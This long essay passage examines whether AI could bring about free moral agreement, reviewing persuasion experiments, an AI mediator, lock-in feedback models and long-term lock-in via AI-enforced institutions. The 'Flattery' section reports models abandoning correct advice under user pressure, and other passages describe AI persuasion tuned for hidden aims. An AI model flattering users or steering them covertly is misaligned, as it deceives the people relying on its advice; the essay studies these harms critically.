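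*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the ten policy positions, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the canvassers by 6.9. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24 and 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

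The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, which cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The systems' advantage disappeared, at least over debaters who had spent eight hours practising against them and studying their replies.

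A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so an unrestricted system made a new claim about every 23 seconds. Nobody could look up each claim that fast while also writing replies. People also failed to notice the errors. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. By the examination test, these people had plenty of reasons but no practical way to judge them. Slowing the systems down might have helped them more than any rule against emotional appeals.

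The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But such a label omits the more important fact that the system had instructions to argue for one side and could have argued fluently for the other. A fair version of the history test would tell people this and then ask for their opinion again.

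### How long the changes lasted

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people from their more recent experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

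The researchers also gave people a £1 bonus each and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

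So one conversation rarely changes a person's mind for good. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who rely on an AI adviser would talk to it thousands of times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects accumulate. Beliefs may also have faded in the experiment because participants went back to friends and newspapers that disagreed with them. If those friends and newspapers had relied on the same adviser, the beliefs might have lasted.

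The people in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and changing one's mind about a tax is different from changing one's religion. They may also have given way more easily on questions they had hardly considered. Moral advice might work differently. Landes, Francis and Everett's 2026 study in *Cognition* reports the finding in its title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. People can also resist one persuader by consulting a rival. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. The companies would then dominate their users' opinions in Pettit's sense, even if everyone had equal access to the systems.

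### An AI mediator

A mediator influences people more gently because it does not argue for a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

People met online in groups, usually of five, to consider questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system chose the draft that would have won a ranked-choice election. People then privately criticised the drafts they had ranked highest, and the system revised them. Each question took about 15 minutes.

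In 75 groups, another participant, who was trained and promised a bonus, also wrote statements as a mediator. People preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Their own opinions also moved closer together, which matters more for moral convergence. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Groups scored higher after using the machine, but not after simply exchanging opinions. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

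This agreement was freer than the persuaders' results in several ways. People knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticise what it wrote. The system had no instructions to favour a conclusion, and the researchers found that bias in the AI did not explain how opinions moved. But they measured opinions immediately after the roughly hour-long session, so the experiment gives no evidence that the changes lasted.

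The treatment of dissent is harder to judge. The machine took account of minority criticisms when it revised a statement, and a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the revisions gave minority views more weight than their numbers justified. Yet support for the majority position increased, a result that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also emphasises in its review of AI and deliberation. A dissenter could therefore see her objection in the final text even as the group moved away from her view.

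Suppose four people want to lower the voting age and a fifth opposes it because she thinks teachers would tell 16-year-olds how to vote. The machine might propose lowering the age provided schools teach politics impartially. She might endorse this as the best available wording without changing her mind. The others have read her objection only in the machine's words, which may be milder than hers. The dissent test requires that people hear a dissenter's reasons, and a smooth summary can unintentionally weaken them.

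The machine also does not correct mistakes that a group shares. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes standards for democratic control of AI, notes that the machine looks only for common ground and does not inform participants. If all five people in a group wrongly believed that no other country let 16-year-olds vote, the machine's statement could repeat the error and everyone might endorse it.

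According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around that goal. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues are fairly open about this. An earlier version of their system could use rules ranging from weighing everyone's preferences equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. Whoever sets the rule can change which statement wins, and participants may never know that another rule would have produced a different one.

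Tessler and colleagues concede that people may reject a result as illegitimate if they cannot see how the machine reached it. They recommend building explicit principles of fairness into such systems and using technical tools to monitor whether the systems follow them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI system ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If the sceptics did not take part, the remaining people might agree more easily, but their agreement would be less representative.

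*Habermolt* (2026) goes further than earlier work by proposing to delegate deliberation to AI representatives, because people using AI mediators must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegation would save a great deal of time, but Habermas held that nobody can say yes or no on another person's behalf. If a billion AI representatives agreed on a moral doctrine overnight, it would still be only a proposal, which the people they represented would have to read and judge for themselves.

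### Whether advice makes opinions alike

People who take advice from AI models may come to hold similar beliefs because the models give similar answers. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models often respond alike to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and most of the rest to a weaver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published the same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

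AI systems may give similar moral answers because developers train them to have similar manners. *Justice After Identity* suggests that later training favours a restrained, institutional style, in which a model acknowledges every perspective, avoids offence and recommends compromise. A person who asked three such systems about euthanasia could easily mistake their shared manners for agreement between three independent judgments.

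Models also learn from the people they advise, which can make people too confident in a common opinion. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that a bridge is unsafe. A week later the postman, who heard it from the neighbour, tells the man the same thing, and the man becomes surer of it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that something similar happens when developers train a model on people's opinions, people hear those opinions from the model, and developers train the next model on what people then say.

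In their mathematical model, an AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone receives new evidence at each step. Each person tells the adviser what she believes, and the adviser combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Neither side corrects for its earlier influence on the other, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

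Whether the people and their AI adviser find the truth depends on (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, where *N* counts the people and the adviser together, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust each side gives the other relative to the trust it gives itself. If this product is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually settles on the true value. If it is greater than 1, they become certain of a false value, and new evidence cannot correct them. With 100 people and one adviser, the product reaches 1 when each side trusts the other a tenth as much as itself (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), so they will go wrong if each trusts the other slightly more than that.

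The result depends on people never talking to one another and never realising that the adviser has learned from them, so the low threshold may be less alarming than it seems. A person who knew where the adviser's opinions came from could discount them, as the man would discount the postman's warning if he knew its source. In this model, learning the history of a belief helps people avoid error as well as showing whether they are free. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that models acquire from sources other than people. They note that people may trust an adviser less as the number of people behind its opinion grows.

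They then used a small language model to simulate 100 people, giving them opinions on four topics taken from an online debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, whose only information was their beliefs. On every topic, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, since one model played every part and followed instructions to trust the authority.

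Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages were. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new model versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety fell after new versions, but only two of these declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor measure of what they believe. A man may stop asking it about religion because he found it unhelpful, while his faith stays the same.

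### Flattery

An AI adviser can also fail by telling each person what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate well-written agreement above a correct objection, so the models learn to agree.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* tested how two models responded to pressure. In each conversation, a user made a disputable claim, the model replied, and the user then insisted or complained without giving a new reason. In the paper's example, a man plans to put all his emergency savings into one cryptocurrency. The model explains why this is risky, but when he says he has done his research and asks it to confirm the plan, it replies that going ahead makes sense.

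Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81 percent of 100. Three independent coders judged that 18 percent of Claude's changes were made for a good reason and that in 49 percent it simply gave in. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11 and 62 percent. The models gave way least when users disputed checkable facts and most on personal and professional questions, where the dispute was about values.

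The test was small, and the researchers wrote the prompts to put the models under stress, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The researchers call their figures for giving in a lower bound, but coders had to count ambiguous cases as giving in, which would tend to make the figures too high. The test did not measure whether users' own beliefs changed.

A flattering adviser would be a poor tool for moral convergence. If it tells a Catholic and an atheist that their own views are sensible, neither has a new reason to move towards the other. A society that used it might appear to have reflected carefully while everyone kept the opinions they started with. The adviser would also fail the examination test, because a person cannot test a belief against an adviser that gives way when she insists.

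In a society that already agreed, the effect of an AI adviser's flattery would depend on what people told it. If a believer expressed only confidence, the adviser would confirm it, but if she admitted a doubt, it might call the doubt reasonable, which could help dissent spread. Either way, she would not know whether the answer depended on the reasons or only on her mood.

### One adviser for everyone

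Agreement is usually some evidence that people are right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independently they reached their views. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority's answer will be right about 98 percent of the time. This follows from a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, which shows how a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members.

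Now suppose the 101 people find an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, and all defer to it. They will then always agree, and will be right 90 percent of the time. Each person is far more reliable than before, but the group is about five times as likely to be wrong. A sensible person might still defer, because doing so makes her more reliable whatever the others do.

| How the 101 people decide | Chance that most of them are right |
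|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 98 percent |
| 25 defer to one adviser and 76 judge independently | 91 percent |
| All defer to one adviser | 90 percent |
| All follow the majority of three independent advisers | 97 percent |

In the second row, only 25 of the 101 people defer to the adviser, but that is enough to make the majority usually wrong when the adviser is wrong. All 25 then vote for the wrong answer, so at least 51 of the other 76 must be right to outvote them, which happens only about one time in eight.

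When everyone defers to the same adviser, their unanimous agreement is only as much evidence as one opinion. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, a vote of 54 to 47 among independent people would be better evidence than a unanimous vote of 101 people who had all asked the same adviser. A visitor who did not know about the adviser would mistakenly think that such a unanimous society could hardly be wrong. Its members might make the same mistake if each thought the others had worked out the answer for themselves.

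The example assumes that the question has a right answer. If moral questions have none, people may still defer on the factual questions that their moral views depend on, and the calculation applies to those. People are also not fully independent even without AI, since they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. A shared adviser would add to this dependence.

### When relying on AI is like relying on an expert

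People have always taken most of their beliefs from others, and nobody concludes that all those beliefs are unfree. A tenant who has never studied law believes her solicitor when he says her landlord cannot evict her. It would be strange to call her belief unfree, and just as strange to call it unfree merely because she had asked an AI system instead.

This reply is right, but it depends on three facts about the solicitor. The tenant can ask a second solicitor who has never met the first. The first solicitor can show her the statute and explain how it applies to her lease. He is not secretly working for the landlord. If any of these facts were different, she would have less reason to trust him and would be less free in doing so. The same conditions apply to AI advice about morality.

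Advisers with different names may not be independent. Two products may use the same underlying model, and models from different companies tend to make similar errors. If three advisers always made the same mistakes, the figure in the last row of the table would fall from 97 percent to 90. Independence would probably require developers with different owners, training data and moral traditions, whose systems sometimes disagreed. People would also have to consult more than one system. If Catholics asked only a Catholic system and utilitarians only a utilitarian one, each group would still depend on a single adviser.

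Checkable reasons are harder to provide in ethics than in law, because there is no statute to look up. But a person can still check whether a moral argument's facts are true, whether its conclusion follows from its premises, and what those premises would imply in other cases. She can then decide whether she still accepts the premises. An adviser can point out a conflict between two of her beliefs and leave her to resolve it, rather than simply announce the right answer. This is close to the division of labour that MacAskill preferred, in which AI systems supply arguments and people keep judging right and wrong.

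The reasons must also come at a pace that people can follow, and the AI persuaders' claims came too fast. A million-page moral argument would be just as hard to follow, even if the developer published all of it. People could divide the checking among themselves, but this would help little if they all used the same AI system.

The last condition is that the developer has no hidden aim, and users cannot verify this by talking to the system. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. They then had other models write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A sect or a political party could probably afford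 to do the same. Each reply would look like ordinary advice, because the bias would come from how replies were selected and users would not see the rejected ones.

Someone other than the developer would therefore have to inspect the system's instructions and training, and be free to publish the results. Hidden aims can be commercial as well as political. A company that wants only satisfied customers may train its system to flatter them, and it should have to disclose this too.

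Human teachers have often met these conditions by accident, because there were too many of them to coordinate. A biased teacher misleads perhaps thirty pupils at a time, and another teacher may correct the damage the next year. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, so one developer's bias could reach a large part of humanity at once. But human teachers have not always met the conditions. The woman whose country had taught one doctrine in every school for a century relied only on people, and it is still doubtful that she held her belief freely.

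Meeting the conditions would probably make agreement slower. If three independent advisers were each right 90 percent of the time, they would disagree on 27 percent of yes-or-no questions. People would then have to think about those questions for themselves, and some would reach different conclusions. But when all three advisers agreed, they would be wrong only about once in 730 cases. A person who followed them would then have much better grounds for her belief than one who had asked a single adviser.

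## Whether agreement could last without force

Suppose everyone alive came to accept one comprehensive doctrine, and did so freely by every test. Rawls could accept this and still hold that their agreement would last only if a state oppressed some of their descendants.

### Small losses over many generations

Suppose that 2 percent of believers leave the doctrine in each generation, and that neither they nor their descendants return. After *t* generations, the share of people who still hold it is 0.98ᵗ, which is about 94 percent after three generations, 82 percent after ten and half after 34 (roughly 850 years, at 25 years per generation). The agreement would pass the historical test of nine-tenths for 75 years, and few people would notice much change in their lifetime. But after the 10,000 years that MacAskill imagined for the long reflection, only about 3 people in 10,000 would still hold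 the doctrine.

Dissenters may also return, as in the earlier model of dissent. If 2 percent of believers leave in each generation and 8 percent of dissenters return, adherence settles at 80 percent. To keep nine-tenths of people in agreement, dissenters would have to return at nine times the rate at which believers leave. If 2 percent of believers keep leaving, adherence can't stay above about 98 percent even if every dissenter returns in the next generation.

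Complete unanimity lasts only if nobody leaves, either because nobody wants to or because something stops them. Near-unanimity allows some departures, but very few over 10,000 years. If dissenters never returned, keeping 90 percent of people in agreement to the end would require that fewer than about one believer in 3,800 leave in each generation.

The rate at which believers leave rose in the Church of Sweden, but it could also fall. If 2 percent of believers left in the first generation and 1 percent in the second, and the rate kept halving, the share of people who hold the doctrine would never fall below about 96 percent. Rawls's claim implies that only oppression could keep the losses this low.

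### Whether good reasons could hold people together

Chemists continue to agree about the periodic table because they have good reasons to accept it. Each new class of students learns the evidence as well as the conclusion, and a student who doubts the conclusion can re-examine the evidence. As a result, almost no one stops accepting the table, and most people who doubt it come to accept it again.

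A moral doctrine could last in the same way if the reasons for it were as strong and as easy to check. Those reasons would have to convince people who had lived very different lives, and outweigh personal motives for rejecting the doctrine, such as resentment of one's parents or love for someone with other beliefs. AI tutors might help by giving every child the best case for the doctrine and the best case against it, which would also guard against its becoming what Mill called a dead dogma. But tutoring wouldn't improve the reasons themselves. If the burdens of judgment leave careful people divided about what is good, honest teaching will keep producing dissenters.

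An agreement that rests on reasons can also end at any time. If someone found a decisive objection, people would hear it through the same open discussion that had sustained the doctrine, and they would change their minds. Believers could predict that their agreement would last, but to guarantee it they would have to stop even good objections from having any effect.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, come close to this distinction. They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-term future. They admit that this covers both a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess and a thoughtful society that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to. They also suggest that, if some form of moral realism is true, institutions that keep doing philosophy might end up behaving similarly wherever they started. An institution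 could then hold on to different values only by refusing to think about some questions.

### Schooling and control of information

People who wanted their values to outlive them have usually failed because they died, could not precisely determine what the next generation would value, and left behind institutions that drifted. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that advanced AI could remove these limits. One essay in the series, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), answers the common objection that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over long periods. It compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

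Schools are the most familiar way to pass on a doctrine without punishing anyone. Human teachers do it imperfectly, because some doubt the doctrine and others bore their pupils. A government that gave every child an AI tutor of the same design could avoid both problems. The tutor might never threaten or lie to a child, and only present the doctrine's side a little more vividly each day for twelve years. That could bring the rate of leaving the doctrine below one in 3,800. The agreement would still fail the origin test, because someone had used power over the children to favour one view.

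Controlling information works best when people have nothing to compare their society with. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Peirce, too, expected comparisons with other nations to weaken an authority's control over opinion. A united civilization would have no other nations to compare itself with.

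New inventions have also broken up old agreements, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. If people eventually invent everything they can, this source of disruption will disappear. So an agreement might last longer than past experience suggests, whether or not people hold it freely. But an agreement maintained by state censorship would still fit Rawls's claim, because censorship overrides a basic liberty even if nobody goes to prison.

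### A constitution that AI systems enforce

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Founders could store whole minds for later officials to consult, which would record their values far more fully than a written constitution. Error-correcting codes would protect the data, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

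AI systems would then do the institution's work. If their values seemed to have shifted, someone could restart an unaltered copy of the original system, tell it about the new situation and ask what it recommended. The institution could also consult many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. A majority vote removes random errors but not errors that all the copies share. A very cautious institution could deal with shared errors by keeping its systems away from any question that might change their values and, in the extreme case, by halting philosophy.

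MacAskill describes how a dominant country or company could use such a system by aligning an AGI with its constitution and building every police and military robot to obey that constitution. He compares the result to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify how the other's robots worked.

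All this depends on aligning AI systems with their makers' intentions, a problem nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate, but they are less sure about trillions. They argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and allow that almost nobody might want to build one they couldn't later change. MacAskill thinks events with very lasting effects are fairly likely within present lifetimes, but writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is "not very confident" they will occur.

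A constitution of this kind fixes what officials do, but it doesn't fix what citizens believe. If it commits the robots to a comprehensive doctrine, they could go on enforcing that doctrine after all but 3 people in 10,000 had given it up. This would be the oppression Rawls described, so his claim would still hold. The oppression would also be much harder to escape, because there would be no human soldiers and police, who have sometimes ended it by refusing to obey.

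If a constitution protected only the basic liberties, robots would use force against people who tried to silence their neighbours, but nobody would have to keep any particular belief. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made through approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

### Long-lived and copied decision-makers

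In the generational model, old believers die and new people take their place. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks the regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

It is unclear how much the deaths of rulers have mattered in the past. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, so most apparently lose power in other ways. Loyal copies and robots could prevent many of those too, since a ruler with an army of copies would not need to fear his generals.

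Long life could also preserve a free agreement. If people lived for 10,000 years and seldom changed their minds, a doctrine they had all accepted might last without anyone oppressing them. But fewer people would then be considering it for the first time. MacAskill mentions a view associated with the physicist Max Planck that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. He suggests that moral progress may work the same way.

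People might also learn to alter their own beliefs directly. In one of MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot makes himself so certain that no later evidence can change his mind. Even if he chose this freely, his belief would fail the examination test from then on. In a similar case, Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free not to be free. MacAskill adds that communities might strongly pressure their members to fix approved beliefs in this way, and then even the original choice would not be free.

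A government does not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If their chance of losing power were 10 percent in the first period and halved in each later one, they would have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10 percent, they would more likely than not lose power within seven periods.

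### Minds designed to agree

Somebody could also build agreement into people from the start. MacAskill expects that most future minds will be AI systems with preferences that somebody has chosen, and that parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children. He thinks the people in a future dictatorship would probably support their leader sincerely, because they had been designed to. The leader would not need a secret police, and nobody would leave even though they were free to.

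One can argue that designing people to agree oppresses nobody. Imagine a designed woman who has every civil liberty. Her library stocks books that defend rival views, nobody watches her, and she could found an opposition party. She has read the books and finds them unappealing. She can't easily complain that her makers should have given her a very different outlook, because they would then have made somebody else. Ordinary parents also pass on temperaments that incline their children towards some beliefs, and nobody considers the children oppressed for it. If oppression requires the state to restrict someone's liberty, a society of people like her would stay united forever without oppression.

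But liberties are valuable partly because people can use them to change their minds. Rawls defined free citizens partly by their capacity to revise their view of the good. If no objection could ever move the designed woman, she would be like a bird bred to be flightless and kept in an open cage. The open door does not prove that the bird is free. Her makers also had more power over her convictions than any censor ever had over a reader's. If they can still alter her, they dominate her in Pettit's sense.

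Whether she agrees freely depends largely on how firmly her makers fixed her beliefs. If they gave her curiosity and a slight leaning towards their doctrine, they did little more than many parents do. If designed people never gave up the doctrine, even after meeting objections that had persuaded many others, their makers had probably left them no real choice.

In the firm case, "oppressed" may be the wrong word, since the state holds nobody down. The agreement is still unfree, because it fails the origin and examination tests. Rawls could reply that his claim covers only people who can revise their beliefs, and that these designed minds cannot. That would save his claim, but he would have to concede that a civilization could stay united forever without oppressing anyone in the ordinary sense.

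Designing new minds can also wrong people who already exist. Suppose a country of 10 million is evenly divided over a doctrine, and its government creates 990 million minds designed to support it. The opposition falls from 50 percent of the population to 0.5 percent without anyone changing their mind. The five million dissenters keep all their rights but no longer have any prospect of winning a vote.

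### Whether the reflection would itself need force

Force might be necessary before people had agreed on anything. During a long reflection, somebody would have to stop impatient groups from acting first.

Hanson argues that many small choices are correlated, so within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would require a real world government, far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war requires. People might also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto ending it, perhaps forever.

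Ord had proposed something narrower. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that humanity could achieve existential security with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, and he warns that a homogenized world government might itself become totalitarian or lock in bad values. Hanson's objection is strong against a ban on all irreversible change, but much weaker against a ban on a few dramatic acts. However, a narrow ban would let the gradual changes Hanson describes continue, and after a thousand years people's values might differ because of those changes rather than because of reflection.

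Even a narrow ban would be hard to keep. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain more by going early than by waiting. If every group knows this, each has a reason to go first. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop them. MacAskill's work on space makes the problem look worse. He estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He also thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely.

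Treaties might change these incentives. One open problem Aldred lists is how a country with a lead in AI could credibly promise to share power later. He suggests that AI systems may be able to make binding commitments in ways people can't, for instance by revealing their source code. If every group could count on a fair share of the galaxies, each would have less reason to race. But some group might still want all of them, so someone would have to enforce the treaty.

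The ban is much less likely to survive a long reflection than a short one. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody broke it, it would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Stocker thinks the best reply to his own objection is that advanced AI could make the reflection very short. He cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could take about a millionth of a second to do all the thinking humans have ever done. But he answers that people would still have to get safely through the period in which they built it. A shorter reflection would need less force to protect it, but would also give people less time to examine its conclusions.

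Stocker also asks why hundreds of generations should give up their interests for distant descendants. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to condemn living people to be caryatids, stone figures holding up a floor for others to dance on. This objection is less serious if ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue, as Ord intended, though some people would still have to abandon plans they cared about.

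The forum writer Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, considers a harsher version in which growth stops. MacAskill had suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that international law might keep any one country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law keeps a company from dominating a market. Larks replies that antitrust law lets a company become a monopoly by fair means, and doubts that anyone could enforce a population limit without atrocities if the growth came from births rather than immigration. Larks also expects that people who could no longer get richer together would compete for existing wealth, partly through moral propaganda. The ideas that spread might then be those that were fun to believe or useful for shaming unbelievers, and the reflection could end in an agreement that nobody had reached by reasoning.

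Rawls's distinction between coercion and oppression helps to separate these cases. A government that stops a company from launching settlement ships coerces it, much as governments already stop private companies from building nuclear weapons, but everyone remains free to believe and argue that the ships should go. A limit on births reaches much further into people's lives, and a ban on advocating early settlement would be plainly oppressive. A ban on launches would be an intermediate case if it applied to a sect whose members believed that God had commanded them to carry life to the stars. It would burden them far more than other people, even if it did not mention their religion.

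Some participants in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defended the proposal as the lesser evil. One agreed that it was rather dystopian but thought that extinction, or an economy of copied minds with drifting values, would be worse. The same commenter noted that most of human history was static by modern standards, so people might adapt quite well to a slower world. Another participant preferred an unconstrained economy of copied minds to a reflection that never ended. So people disagree about whether to reflect and about what reflection would conclude, and those who opposed the reflection would be the first to be coerced.

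Humanity may have no clean way to secure its safety before it reflects. The forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, gives the objection that reaching existential security would require irreversible decisions about matters the reflection was supposed to settle, such as global governance and cognitive enhancement. Larks would prefer humanity to reflect while it grows and settles space. This would need much less coercion, but the settlers might lock in the outcome before anyone had finished reflecting.

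### Keeping an agreement open to revision

MacAskill uses *viatopia* to mean a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In such a world, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish and many futures would remain possible. The long reflection is one version of viatopia. People who had already agreed could try to stay in a similar state, so that their descendants could change course.

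To keep agreement free, a society would have to protect dissent even when hardly anyone dissented. The law could guarantee dissenters a hearing as well as their safety, and AI systems could enforce that guarantee without favouring any doctrine. MacAskill's proposals for preventing dictatorship would also help. He recommends communication tools that are hard to censor, several independent suppliers of military AI, and wide access to very capable AI advisers. If the agreement lasted under these protections, that would be some evidence that people still found the reasons for it convincing.

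Dissenters also need somewhere to go. Larks notes that people's ability to flee to the hills used to limit how badly an empire could treat them, and that communist governments had to keep their people in at gunpoint. But migration is an imperfect guide to which society is better. A country whose people had no children might attract many of its neighbour's young people because it was slightly more pleasant, but it could not survive without these migrants.

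Members of a united civilization could escape it only by leaving for space. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a dominant institution intent on surviving would prevent this. Dissenters who left might be safe in a distant star system that nobody could conquer, but they might also set up a tyranny there that nobody could stop. A right to leave therefore conflicts with the ban on early settlement. Letting dissenters govern themselves somewhere within the solar system would partly solve this, since others could still reach them and their children could come back.

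Expiry dates on agreements would make each generation decide again whether to keep them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, and that frequent revision would encourage faction and deprive a government of the respect that comes with age. MacAskill favours renewal clauses for major new laws and institutions, especially on matters that people don't yet understand, such as the rights of AI systems. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States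 were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

An expiry date would also answer Hanson's worry about a reflection that never ends, because people who wanted to continue it would have to win the argument again. MacAskill warns that rivals may spend enormous resources fighting over each renewal. Jefferson's reason for starting again after 19 years was that the earth belongs to the living generation, which no longer applies if the same people are still alive. But MacAskill suspects that, over long enough periods, we should treat a person's future self as somebody else.

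Rules that expire unless renewed are a weak defence against irreversible acts. Over 10,000 years, people would have to renew a ban on settling other stars more than 500 times at Jefferson's interval. If each renewal had a 1 percent chance of failing, the ban would have about one chance in 200 of lasting that long, and a single lapse might give someone enough time to launch. Limits on irreversible acts may therefore need to be harder to change than other laws. MacAskill suggests starting with modest measures, such as a treaty clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's.

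### Acting for people who may disagree

Suppose people reach a free agreement, keep all these safeguards for a thousand years and then settle the reachable galaxies according to their doctrine. A thousand years later, most of their descendants reject that doctrine. The settlers have not obviously coerced them.

Nobody threatened the space settlers' descendants, and every generation does things that later ones can't undo. The sailors and colonists who wiped out the dodo did not coerce people today who would like to see one. Waiting is also irreversible, because distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands. If the space settlers had waited until they were sure nobody would ever object, they would also have made a choice for their descendants.

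The case is different if the settlers leave machines behind to keep the galaxies as they planned. When a descendant tries to use a planet for something else, a robot stops her. That is coercion even in the narrowest sense, and her ancestors' free agreement does not count as her own. If the robots also silence people who question the doctrine, the settlers have arranged for it to be enforced oppressively after their deaths. Property law could have some of the same effect without special machines if every star system already had an owner who refused to sell.

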